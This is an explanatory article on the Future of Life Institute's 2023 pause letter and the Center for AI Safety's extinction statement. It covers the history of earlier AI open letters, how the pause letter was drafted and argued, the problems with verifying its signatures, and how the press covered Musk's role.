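# The 2023 AI pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement: how each was designed and received

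## Open letters about AI before 2023, and the situation in March 2023

The pause letter and the extinction statement are public warnings about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) from the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter", dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, titled "Statement on AI Risk", on 30 May. Its signatories declared in a single sentence of 22 words that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

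The pause letter makes a policy demand, meaning that it asks named actors to take a specific action. The extinction statement makes no such demand; its organisers settled for a minimal claim, one so short that people who disagree on much else can all sign it. Both choices have drawbacks. The Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls open letters monuments to compromise in an essay whose opening appears on the London Review of Books' *From the next issue* page. She argues that signatories end up with a minimal statement that all of them accept or, worse, a maximal one that none of them fully believes.

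### What an open letter can do

UO Matters' blog post *Why professors shouldn't sign petitions* reproduces the philosopher Agnes Callard's definition from the New York Times: an open letter argues for a position and then lists the people who endorse it, whose number and respectability help persuade readers. A research paper, by contrast, has a handful of authors and a readership in one field. A private briefing may impress the official who hears it, but nobody outside the room learns who was worried.

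Callard objects to the practice, at least among philosophers, because she regards persuasion by majority or authority as an unsound way to inquire. She likens it to a doctor's use of an unsound procedure. *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (2019), a reply in The Faculty Lounge, counters that medicine depends heavily on consensus and that nobody wants doctors to keep quiet about their shared opinion of a treatment's safety. That is a fair answer for medicine, where trials support the consensus, but there can be no trial for human extinction. In *Facing ai extinction*, an essay for New Scientist, David Krueger (2023) conceded that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system will kill everyone. A letter on this subject therefore depends more on who signs it than a letter on vaccines would, which makes Callard's worry more serious here. The lack of trials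 also leaves the public with little besides informed opinion to go on.

A letter signed by well-known people also gives journalists a dated event to report, unlike a warning that researchers have repeated in papers for years. Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* (2020) reported that scientists turned to letters during the Covid pandemic because papers were getting lost among the volume of new research, and a letter showed how much scholarly opinion supported a position. More than 6,900 scientists and health workers had signed one such letter by the end of November 2020. Scholars on both sides of the dispute over Covid policy wrote letters, so how much support a position appeared to have depended on which letter a reader saw.

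A letter can also reach people who already half agree with it but think they are alone. It can do this by creating common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. New Books Network's *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* takes the example of driving on the right from a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker. A driver can relax on a two-way road because she knows the rule and counts on the oncoming driver to know it and to expect the same of her. In *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, Pinker uses the emperor's new clothes to show how a public remark creates this state. The crowd could already see that the emperor was naked, but once the boy said so aloud, each onlooker knew that the others saw it too, and deference gave way to ridicule. A published list of signatures can do the same for a profession whose members privately share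 a worry. If they do not share it, the list is only an appeal to authority, and how many AI researchers shared it before 2023 is disputed.

The phrase "Overton window" comes up constantly in discussion of both texts. Lehman (2009), then president of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, explained the idea, which came from his late colleague Joseph Overton. All possible policies on a subject can be ordered from less free to more free, and only a group of neighbouring policies is politically acceptable at any given time. A national ban on alcohol was inside the American window in 1920, but a candidate who proposed one today would look absurd. In Lehman's view, politicians rarely move the window and instead react to where social movements have put it. According to Brown's summary on an Oxford ethics blog, Overton concluded that think tanks achieve little by pressing for a policy the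 public finds unacceptable, and more by shifting the range of acceptable policies.

Writers on AI use the term more loosely, to mean the range of opinions a person can voice in public without losing standing. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven meant something close to this when he wrote, in an article that OODA Loop excerpted, that the window had shifted and a once extreme view of AI risk had become a mainstream talking point. The two senses differ in practice, since a researcher may be free to say that AI could kill everyone long before any minister can propose to halt its development.

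### The two organisations

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and launched it that May at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists them as Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tallinn had co-founded Skype, and Tegmark, an MIT professor, was the institute's president in 2023. Tallinn had also helped to found CSER, a sister centre in Cambridge, England. CSER's notice of the launch, *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), gives the institute's mission as support for research and initiatives "for safeguarding life" and for optimistic visions of the future. Both groups use "existential risks" to mean dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI was one of several such risks for the institute,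 which has also campaigned against nuclear weapons and against weapons that select their targets without human intervention.

The Future of Life Institute had been publishing open letters for eight years when its staff prepared the pause letter. Its *FLI Open Letters* page lists about a dozen from before 2023. An appeal about autonomous weapons has more than 34,000 signatures, while a letter from AI and robotics companies to a United Nations weapons convention has 110.

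The Center for AI Safety was much younger. Dan Hendrycks founded it in 2022, after a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. A TIME profile of Hendrycks described it as a San Francisco non-profit with more than a dozen employees. The center's stated mission, to reduce "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", is narrower than the institute's. Its *About us* page divides the work into research, field-building (bringing more people into safety research) and advocacy. The center runs a computing cluster and an introductory course, according to its page *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*.

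### The letters of 2015 and 2017

The institute's first AI letter grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of January 2015, where researchers met economists, lawyers and ethicists. Over 70 people had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total has since passed 11,000. The text, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. Signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and an attached document gave examples. They set no deadline and asked no company to change its conduct. The letter does not use the word "extinction" and refers to the dangers of AI only as "potential pitfalls".

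Researchers who signed were asking for more work and more money for their own field, so it is no surprise that nearly everyone could sign. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, all did. So did all three founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long warned of catastrophe, also signed. Krueger recalls in his memoir *Diary of a Doomer* that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the danger of uncontrolled AI in those years, so their signatures were evidence only that they favoured safety research.

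Press coverage would have given many newspaper readers a different impression of the letter. The institute's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists 13 outlets that covered it, including the BBC and CNBC. One trade report, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase that does not appear in the letter. Reporters had some reason to read it that way, since both Hawking and Musk had described AI as a grave danger in 2014. The blog post *observations and a hypothesis on the harpers letter* (2020), about a quite different controversy over free debate, raises the question of how far an open letter's meaning depends on its text and how far on who else has signed it and where it appears. The signatures evidently had a large effect on how the January 2015 letter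 was read.

The letter also brought in money. On 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research grants to carry out its recommendation, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The institute administered the grants. Few open letters have so direct a result, and this one did because a single signatory could fund the research it recommended.

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, from 3 to 8 January 2017. Participants met in small groups to discuss "what basic principles we could all agree on" (*FLI January 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). The resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 short norms under three headings: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Under the fifth, teams developing AI should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The twenty-second would put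 strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves.

Under the twenty-first principle, existential risks must be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". People who think the risk is large and people who think it negligible can both sign this, because the effort required depends on how large they think the risk is. The principles were not binding and had no means of enforcement. Several thousand people eventually signed on to them as standards for the field, and the State of California formally endorsed the list in August 2018.

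### How researchers spoke of extinction

On 2 February 2026 Krueger, by then a professor at the University of Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that the risk of human extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic" for most of his career (*Evidence*, 2026). Researchers, he said, feared for their careers if they talked about it. He told the committee that he had worried about the subject since 2012 and had hoped to find that the experts had good reasons for their calm, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. In his view, the silence had delayed the public debate by years.

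Krueger is a well-placed witness, but he has a stake in the matter because he initiated the extinction statement. His opening testimony gave no example of a career that had suffered. His April 2023 New Scientist essay instead emphasizes what he called cultural and historical causes. In his account, after several rounds of inflated hopes, most AI researchers had stopped asking by 2012 what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence, and had turned to narrow tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, people in the field dismissed them as ignorant and their fears as science fiction.

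In his memoir, Krueger describes attitudes that the word "taboo" only partly captures. Around 2014, his colleagues dismissed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as mere philosophy, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as a man of the era before machine learning. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about AI's dangers to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Krueger describes a "respectful response" era beginning around 2016. A major machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety, and people who asked about his work now said it sounded cool instead of mocking it, then went back to their own topics. He felt they were being polite to him as they would be to a member of a cult.

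Other evidence counts against a general silence. Russell had spoken on the subject at a leading AI conference in 2013, and in April 2014 he, Hawking and Tegmark published an article on it for the general public. All three had secure positions, so their freedom to speak is weak evidence of a doctoral student's. But Vael (2022), a postdoctoral researcher, shared a Stanford seminar talk in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)* that laid out the arguments for existential risk from AI.

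Perhaps many researchers kept quiet because they were not worried. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a later survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest concern, and it was not among the ten most frequent concerns. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still name disinformation as her chief worry because she sees it every day. Still, the survey fits the indifference that Krueger met at conferences better than it fits widespread fear among researchers. Some probably did fear for their careers, but lack of interest was more common. Neither Krueger nor the survey gives a count of the researchers who were worried and hid it, the group for whom a list of signatures could create common knowledge.

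In the spring of 2023, people outside the field could still laugh at the subject. Krueger opened his essay with a White House press conference at which the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that speakers encourage such reactions when they treat their own belief as shameful. Much has changed since then. In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic named Hubinger said publicly that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many observers took his post for a communications blunder or marketing.

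### March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, at the end of November 2022. Within weeks, people who didn't follow AI research had seen what large language models, systems that learn from vast amounts of text, could do. On 14 March 2023, the company released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model. It declined to publish the model's size or training details, citing both competition and safety.

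By March 2023 AI companies were competing openly. In February Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had put an OpenAI model into its search engine Bing, the same week Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded with safety as its declared purpose, released its model Claude on the same day as GPT-4. Google opened Bard to its first public users on 21 March, the day before the date on the pause letter. Later that year Hendrycks, by then an adviser to Musk's new competitor, xAI, told TIME that he thought competitive pressures were "the largest risk factor".

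## What the pause letter asked for and why

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter for companies caught up in this competition. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March, they consulted Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the unnamed heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. The institute warns there that its answers do not necessarily reflect signatories' views, so the page is good evidence of what the institute meant but not of what anyone else thought they were endorsing.

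The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but most people could not read it until about a week later. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the date he signed, the same day Fortune and other outlets reported the letter. The Future of Life Institute had circulated the text under an embargo, an agreement not to make it public before a set time. Somebody shared it on social media before the staff were ready, and some false names got onto the list of signatories.

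### The text, part by part

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The drafters cite twelve books and papers, along with press interviews in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged risks and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, urged caution. The interviews probably persuade more people than the books and papers, since it is hard to dismiss a warning from someone building the technology. The drafters also write that "extensive research" has shown the risks. This overstates the support from some of the cited works, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which are arguments about systems that nobody has built. The wording could lose machine learning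 researchers who expect "shown" to mean data.

The pause letter quotes the 2017 Asilomar principles on the need to manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". Many people who had signed those principles worked at the largest labs by 2023, so the quotation reminded them of something they had already accepted. The letter then accuses the labs of being in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. Anyone who thought of GPT-4 as a program for predicting text would have objected to the word "minds".

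The letter then asks, in four separate questions, whether we should let machines flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth", automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. Few people would answer yes to any of them. The order also helps, because readers who have just agreed about propaganda, which they can already see online, will find it easier to agree about the replacement of humanity. But each question assumes that what it describes could happen, and readers who think nonhuman minds are a fantasy will feel pushed. The letter doesn't use the word "extinction", and comes closest to it when it mentions replacement and loss of control.

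The pause letter then declares that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. That gives people who have strong opinions about Silicon Valley but none about AI a reason to sign. The line is awkward because Elon Musk, an unelected tech leader himself, is near the top of the list of signatories.

OpenAI had recently published a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with people at almost any task. The company wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. It added that the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased compute, the computing power used in training. The letter quotes this and replies: "We agree. That point is now." The reply is clever because OpenAI had already accepted the idea in principle and could dispute only the timing. But OpenAI's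 statement supports less than the letter asked for. A limit on the growth of compute would let the leading companies keep building larger systems, only more slowly, whereas the letter's signatories wanted them to stop.

The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 immediately, for "at least 6 months". Very few companies could train such a system, as the institute's staff pointed out in the FAQ, so most of the researchers they hoped would sign had nothing to give up. The pause was to cover "all key actors", so that no lab would lose ground by stopping alone, and to be "public and verifiable", so that labs could check whether the others were cheating. The staff believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

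The drafters proposed no way to verify a pause, as Wired's reporters noted in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. The article also quotes an earlier version of the demand, which included "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to stop. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company was not training GPT-5, and the final version of the letter omits the phrase. The mistake was embarrassing for a letter that relied on the authority of experts. It also illustrates why verification would have been hard, since the institute had Bengio and Russell to advise it and was still wrong about what the best-known AI company was training.

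If the labs did not quickly agree to pause, the letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not specify a government, law or deadline. The call for government action answers the objection that companies will never restrain themselves, but it does not persuade readers who trust governments even less. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), a post on EA Forum, JWS supported the letter partly because they saw the US government as one of the few actors able to coordinate companies in a race. JWS noted that commenters on the neighbouring site LessWrong were much more sceptical of government. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, pointed to the plural "governments" and hoped the leading signatories would also approach labs in China.

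During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal trials that here puts the burden of proof on the developer. A footnote claims "ample legal precedent" and cites the OECD's AI principles, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a weaker test because it allows a reasonable amount of risk, as regulators do with cars. Two paragraphs earlier, the letter had asked only for confidence that the risks of powerful AI "will be manageable". An engineer who took the stricter phrase literally might conclude that no powerful system could ever pass, and that the six-month pause was in effect a ban.

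The drafters seem to have expected that reaction, because they go straight on to assure readers that they do not want to pause AI development in general. Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate should continue. Meanwhile, AI developers should help policymakers to set up seven things "at a minimum":

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute
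- watermarks and other ways to tell real content from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

A reader who thinks the pause is hopeless can still sign in support of this list, and officials get proposals they have the authority to act on. But every added item gives somebody a reason not to sign.

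The letter ends cheerfully, with the promise of a long "AI summer" and a reminder that society has paused dangerous technologies before. The footnoted examples are human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more dangerous to study them. None of these was a popular commercial product. The FAQ has a better precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted some experiments agreed on rules for doing the research safely. That pause was temporary and productive, as the institute wanted the AI pause to be. But unlike the biologists, who were pausing their own experiments, the AI companies would have had to hold back from a market.

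### The policy brief of 12 April

Three weeks after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a 14-page brief for governments. It makes seven recommendations, meant to apply "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". Most of them turn an item on the letter's list into a measure legislators could draft.

The section on compute goes furthest beyond the letter. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before governments granted them access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. The staff also wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. They compared the nearly $100 billion of private investment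 in AI in 2022 with an estimate of about 100 people working full-time on safety, which they called a likely lower bound. They proposed that any new national AI laboratory reserve at least a quarter of its resources for safety research.

None of the seven recommendations is a moratorium. The letter had called on governments to impose one if the labs refused to pause, and by 12 April no lab had agreed to stop. The staff still call a pause necessary in their conclusion, but they had evidently decided to press officials for measures that did not depend on one. They also discuss the worst case more openly than the letter did. A footnote cites a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would be extremely bad for humanity, on the level of extinction.

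### Three weaknesses in the design

The first problem with the demand was that nobody had said how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's staff answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This is sensible, because a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training but can test a system's abilities only once the system exists. But the staff gave no figure in either the FAQ or the brief, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took. The brief relies on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took roughly 700% more compute than the next largest model.

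If that estimate was right, a limit at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI at once but let its competitors train systems about eight times larger than any they had built. The limit would also have weakened over time. The staff concede in the brief that better algorithms will reduce the resources training requires, so a pause of several years would have needed a threshold that kept falling.

The length of the pause also caused confusion. The letter called for "at least 6 months", but Fortune (2023) reported a call for "a six-month moratorium", and many others read it the same way. The institute encouraged this reading by writing "for 6 months" in the first answer of its FAQ and by titling a September press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). On the letter's first anniversary, the institute's post on X, reprinted in its newsletter (Future of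 Life Institute, 2024), again described "a six-month pause". On the same day, Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote "at least six months" in *The Pause Letter* (2024).

The two readings lead to different arguments. To people who feared that other countries would catch up, the staff replied that six months was too short for that. To people who wondered what anyone could achieve in six months, they replied that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer". These answers are difficult to reconcile. In the brief, they describe the demand differently again, as a pause until labs have protocols that ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. That condition has no end date and could have kept the labs waiting for years. Such a demand would have been easier to defend on safety grounds but much harder to get signatures for. By writing "at least", the drafters allowed people with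 either view to sign, but headlines were always likely to omit such a short phrase.

The drafters also put present harms, job losses and loss of control into one text. The notes to *Should we halt progress in AI?*, a podcast interview with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, criticise them for combining near-term disruption, such as deepfakes and lost work, with the longer-term threat of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The notes infer from the signatories that the drafters must have done this deliberately to get more people to sign. That is a guess about their motive, but the mixture did attract people who would not have signed a letter about loss of control alone. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Wired that he disagreed with parts of the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He signed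 because he thought people needed experience with one model before companies rushed to build the next.

It also put people off, for opposite reasons. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked the institute to remove his name a day after signing, as scientists argued over what to demand. Wired's reporters described him as one of those who thought the letter focused on long-term risks when existing systems already posed threats. On EA Forum, Tristan Williams thought the question about propaganda was important but strayed from the danger that most worried the community there. Colbourn replied that a moratorium needed the support of a global majority, and that it did not matter if some supporters had other reasons.

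Colbourn is right about coalitions, but this coalition's members were concerned about different problems, and the pause could solve only some of them. The institute's staff said the pause would not affect systems already on the market. People could have kept using GPT-4 to produce propaganda and automate jobs throughout the six months. A halt to training stronger systems was relevant to loss of control, and it would have kept the other harms from growing for a while. The letter's only remedies for harm from existing AI were in its list of governance measures.

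The letter's main text does not mention discrimination by AI systems, a long-standing concern of many researchers. The institute's staff added it within days in their newsletter, where *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023) put bias and discrimination first among the harms and gave the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt." The newsletter's case for the pause does not mention loss of control, so subscribers who had read only the newsletter would have had a rather different idea of what they were signing.

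### Asking for a pause without expecting one

Max Tegmark's account of the letter six months later helps explain its vagueness. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, he said that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He believed that many people were anxious about AI's progress but kept quiet for fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers". His key goal was to make them feel safe asking whether development should slow down. He also told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. Jaan Tallinn said in the institute's September press release that he had supported the letter to publicize AI experts' growing fears and to see how people responded.

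By then the companies had ignored the demand, so both men had a reason to say they had wanted something else. Evidence from closer to the event partly supports them. In a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the letter on LessWrong, a person who had seen the "kitchen side" of the effort hoped it would create common knowledge that many people feared whatever came after GPT-4. The newsletter of 31 March also describes the physicists who unsuccessfully petitioned the American government in 1945 not to use the atomic bomb on Japan, then asks how likely AI labs are to pause under commercial and geopolitical pressure. An organisation that expected to succeed would probably not have chosen that comparison. In the FAQ of the same day, however, the staff said their "central hope" was that the companies would pause and coordinate. People can hope for something they don't expect, so Tegmark's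 account may well be true, but readers could not have guessed it from the FAQ.

There are good reasons to demand a pause. A company can agree that AI is worrying and change nothing, but if it is asked to stop training for six months, it has to say yes or explain why not. The demand also gives pollsters a question that people can answer, and its extremity can make smaller requests, such as compulsory audits, look moderate. Chris Leong thought complaints about the letter's timing had some validity, but he still urged EA Forum readers to support it because he saw it as opening the Overton window. Colbourn argued that this letter, released while the shock of GPT-4 was fresh, would do more good than a much better one two months later.

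Holly Elmore of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an indefinite global pause, said on the institute's own podcast, in *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, that if the institute had listened to "what everybody was telling them in the community" it would never have released the letter. She thinks those advisers misjudged the public, which polls soon showed to be largely favourable. Elmore has a stake in the question and was speaking on a friendly programme, and in that passage she names none of the people who gave the advice. The letter did meet plenty of hostility after its release, at least on LessWrong, where Williams found the comments generally brutal, but the public record does not show how many insiders objected beforehand.

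The case against the letter is mainly about credibility. A commenter called MaxRa expected the public to become much more willing to regulate AI as its effects grew, and was wary of risking reputation early on a text that might not be well thought through. Leong reported that others feared it would look like "crying wolf", and he noted that it is hard to get people to do the same thing twice. A demand with a time limit makes this worse, because everyone can see when it has failed. If the companies refuse, they also learn that they can disregard thousands of signatures, including Bengio's and Russell's, without much trouble.

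How much the letter's weaknesses matter depends on its purpose. It lacked a compute figure, a way to check compliance and a rule for when training could resume, all of which a real pause would have needed. A journalist or a senator can ask whether AI companies should slow down without these details, so the letter was good enough for Tegmark's purpose. But more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed a call for a pause by the time the FAQ appeared, and Tegmark did not tell the press until September that he had never expected a pause.

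## Who signed the pause letter and how signatures were checked

The institute's staff wrote privately to some of the chief executives and professors on the list before publication, and the rest signed through a form on the letter's web page that was open to everyone. In *Why They're Worried*, a study of early signatories, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report that the institute personally approached hundreds of top researchers and people in industry, and got their signatures, "weeks before the letter was published".

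"Weeks" overstates how long people had to sign the finished letter. It mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, and cites an ABC News interview with Sam Altman from 16 March, so nobody could have signed the finished text before 16 March. That was six days before the letter's printed date of 22 March, which Struckman and Kupiec treat as the date of publication, and thirteen days before the public could read it on 29 March. The staff may have approached people earlier with a rougher draft. They were still changing the wording after outsiders had seen it, since Wired's reporters quoted a version with the mistaken reference to GPT-5, and anyone who signed that version agreed to a claim that the institute then dropped.

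Journalists also had the text in advance, under the embargo. Stein-Perlman's forum post linking to the letter is timestamped 04:04 on 29 March. If the forum's clock runs on Universal Time, that was just after midnight in New York and still Tuesday evening in California. The time difference would explain why Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* dates publication to Tuesday, while GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) gives Wednesday. Fortune's story followed at 6:34 that morning, New York time.

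### How false names got onto the list

At first, names typed into the form appeared on the public page without being checked, and staff deleted them later if they noticed a problem. That might have done little harm while only invited people knew the address, but the address leaked early on social media and pranksters began signing. According to Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an article for the online magazine Pirate Wires, the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the embargo had lifted. Altman was the head of OpenAI, so a real signature would have meant he was calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that staff had removed them and "tightened our vetting process".

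The signature checks were not tight enough. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo lifted, and the rapper Ja Rule appeared to have joined the top signatories. Somebody also entered Xi Jinping, with a string of decorations and a misspelling of "People's Republic". Few readers can have believed that entry, but the false one for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the field's best-known researchers, was more damaging because it was plausible. He had signed the institute's mild 2015 letter. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the new one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which drew on The Guardian.

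The staff then stopped displaying new signatures while they checked them. In a notice above the list, which Gorrell copied, they attributed the halt to "high demand" and did not mention forgeries. They also said they had verified the signatures near the top directly. The Future of Life Institute was more candid in its FAQ of 31 March, where it admitted to "verification challenges", blamed the leak and said that it had improved its process.

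The leak caused only part of the trouble, because Altman's name reappeared after the embargo, when the staff already knew about the forgeries. The main mistake was publishing signatures before checking them. Even without the leak, an open form attached to a letter on the morning news would have attracted pranksters.

Two people ran an earlier petition asking the New York Times not to print the real name of the blogger Scott Alexander. They checked new submissions every hour or two, read every name before publishing it and asked other people about any they doubted. One of them offered to help the Future of Life Institute, and estimated that checking emails would delay prominent signatories by 6 to 48 hours. Two people could not have kept up with the pause letter, since reading 30,000 names at ten seconds each would take more than 80 hours. But the institute could have launched with only the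 people it had invited and made the rest wait, with almost no downside. According to the rules beside its letters, it now requires email confirmation and staff review before any name appears.

Better evidence soon emerged for the most prominent names. A Reuters reporter, Krystal Hu, confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, had signed. Max Tegmark vouched for Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Tegmark was not an independent source, but Bengio (2023) also wrote on his website that he had signed. Still, several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it", which was a serious problem for a letter that relied on its signatories' names for influence.

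### The people who did sign

The most prominent researchers to sign were Stuart Russell and Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising language models, also signed. The best-known signatories outside research were Musk and Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple. Others included the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang; Rachel Bronson, president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists; and founders of Pinterest and of the cryptocurrency company Ripple.

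Very few signatories worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable systems. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* found three researchers from DeepMind and one Google developer among the first 1,125 signatories. Vice also mentioned staff from Microsoft. On 30 March, Fortune (2023) reported that nobody from OpenAI had signed, though the institute was still vetting names.

All three founders of DeepMind signed the 2015 letter, which recommended more research on safety. Lab employees who signed in 2023 would have been telling their employer to stop its most important project, so the missing names are weak evidence of what people inside the labs thought. Their absence still hurt the letter, because lab staff knew what the companies were training. One well-informed signatory from OpenAI could have prevented the institute's mistake about GPT-5.

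Some company heads had a motive to sign, since a pause would have held OpenAI back the most. Mostaque's company competed with OpenAI in image generation. But after signing, he tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was "the best idea", which is some evidence that he wasn't trying to hold back a competitor.

### Musk in the headlines

Musk's history with OpenAI was longer and more bitter. Kahn (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that Musk had co-founded the company in 2015, been its biggest early donor, broken with it in 2018, and lately criticised it for taking billions of dollars from Microsoft. The article has a photograph of Musk at the top and mentions Bengio at the end of the paragraph on signatories, after the founders of Pinterest and Ripple.

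Other outlets made similar choices. Hypebeast's *Elon Musk and AI Experts Pen Open Letter Demanding Pause* described Musk, a signatory, as an author. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, left Musk out of his headline but introduced the institute in his first sentence as "funded and advised by Elon Musk". The main headline of Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also omits him, but he is first in the article's list of signatories. GBH's headline refers only to "tech leaders", but Musk is the first one named in the story.

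The Future of Life Institute had not presented Musk as the leader. Its newsletter of 31 March listed him fourth, after Bengio, Wozniak and Harari. But the staff put him near the top of the published list, even though they had seen in 2015 how much attention he attracts.

Musk's signature shifted some of the discussion from AI to Musk himself. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, said in a news story carried by GBH that a pause was a good idea but the letter was too vague. He also called it "deeply hypocritical" of Musk to sign, given how hard Tesla had fought against accountability for its self-driving cars. Tegmark explained that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter, The Asia Business Daily reported, and dismissed as laughable the idea that Musk was trying to slow his competitors.

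News coverage continued to identify the pause letter with Musk and Wozniak. Two months later, Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) called it "the one signed by Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak", and in September The Guardian singled out the same two men from more than 30,000 signatories. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the letter's dire tone and famous names had earned it "both attention and pushback". That seems right, although nobody can say how the letter would have been received without Musk. With only Bengio and Russell heading the list, it would probably have had fewer readers and prompted less argument about Tesla.

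### How many people signed

Published totals range from about a thousand to more than fifty thousand.

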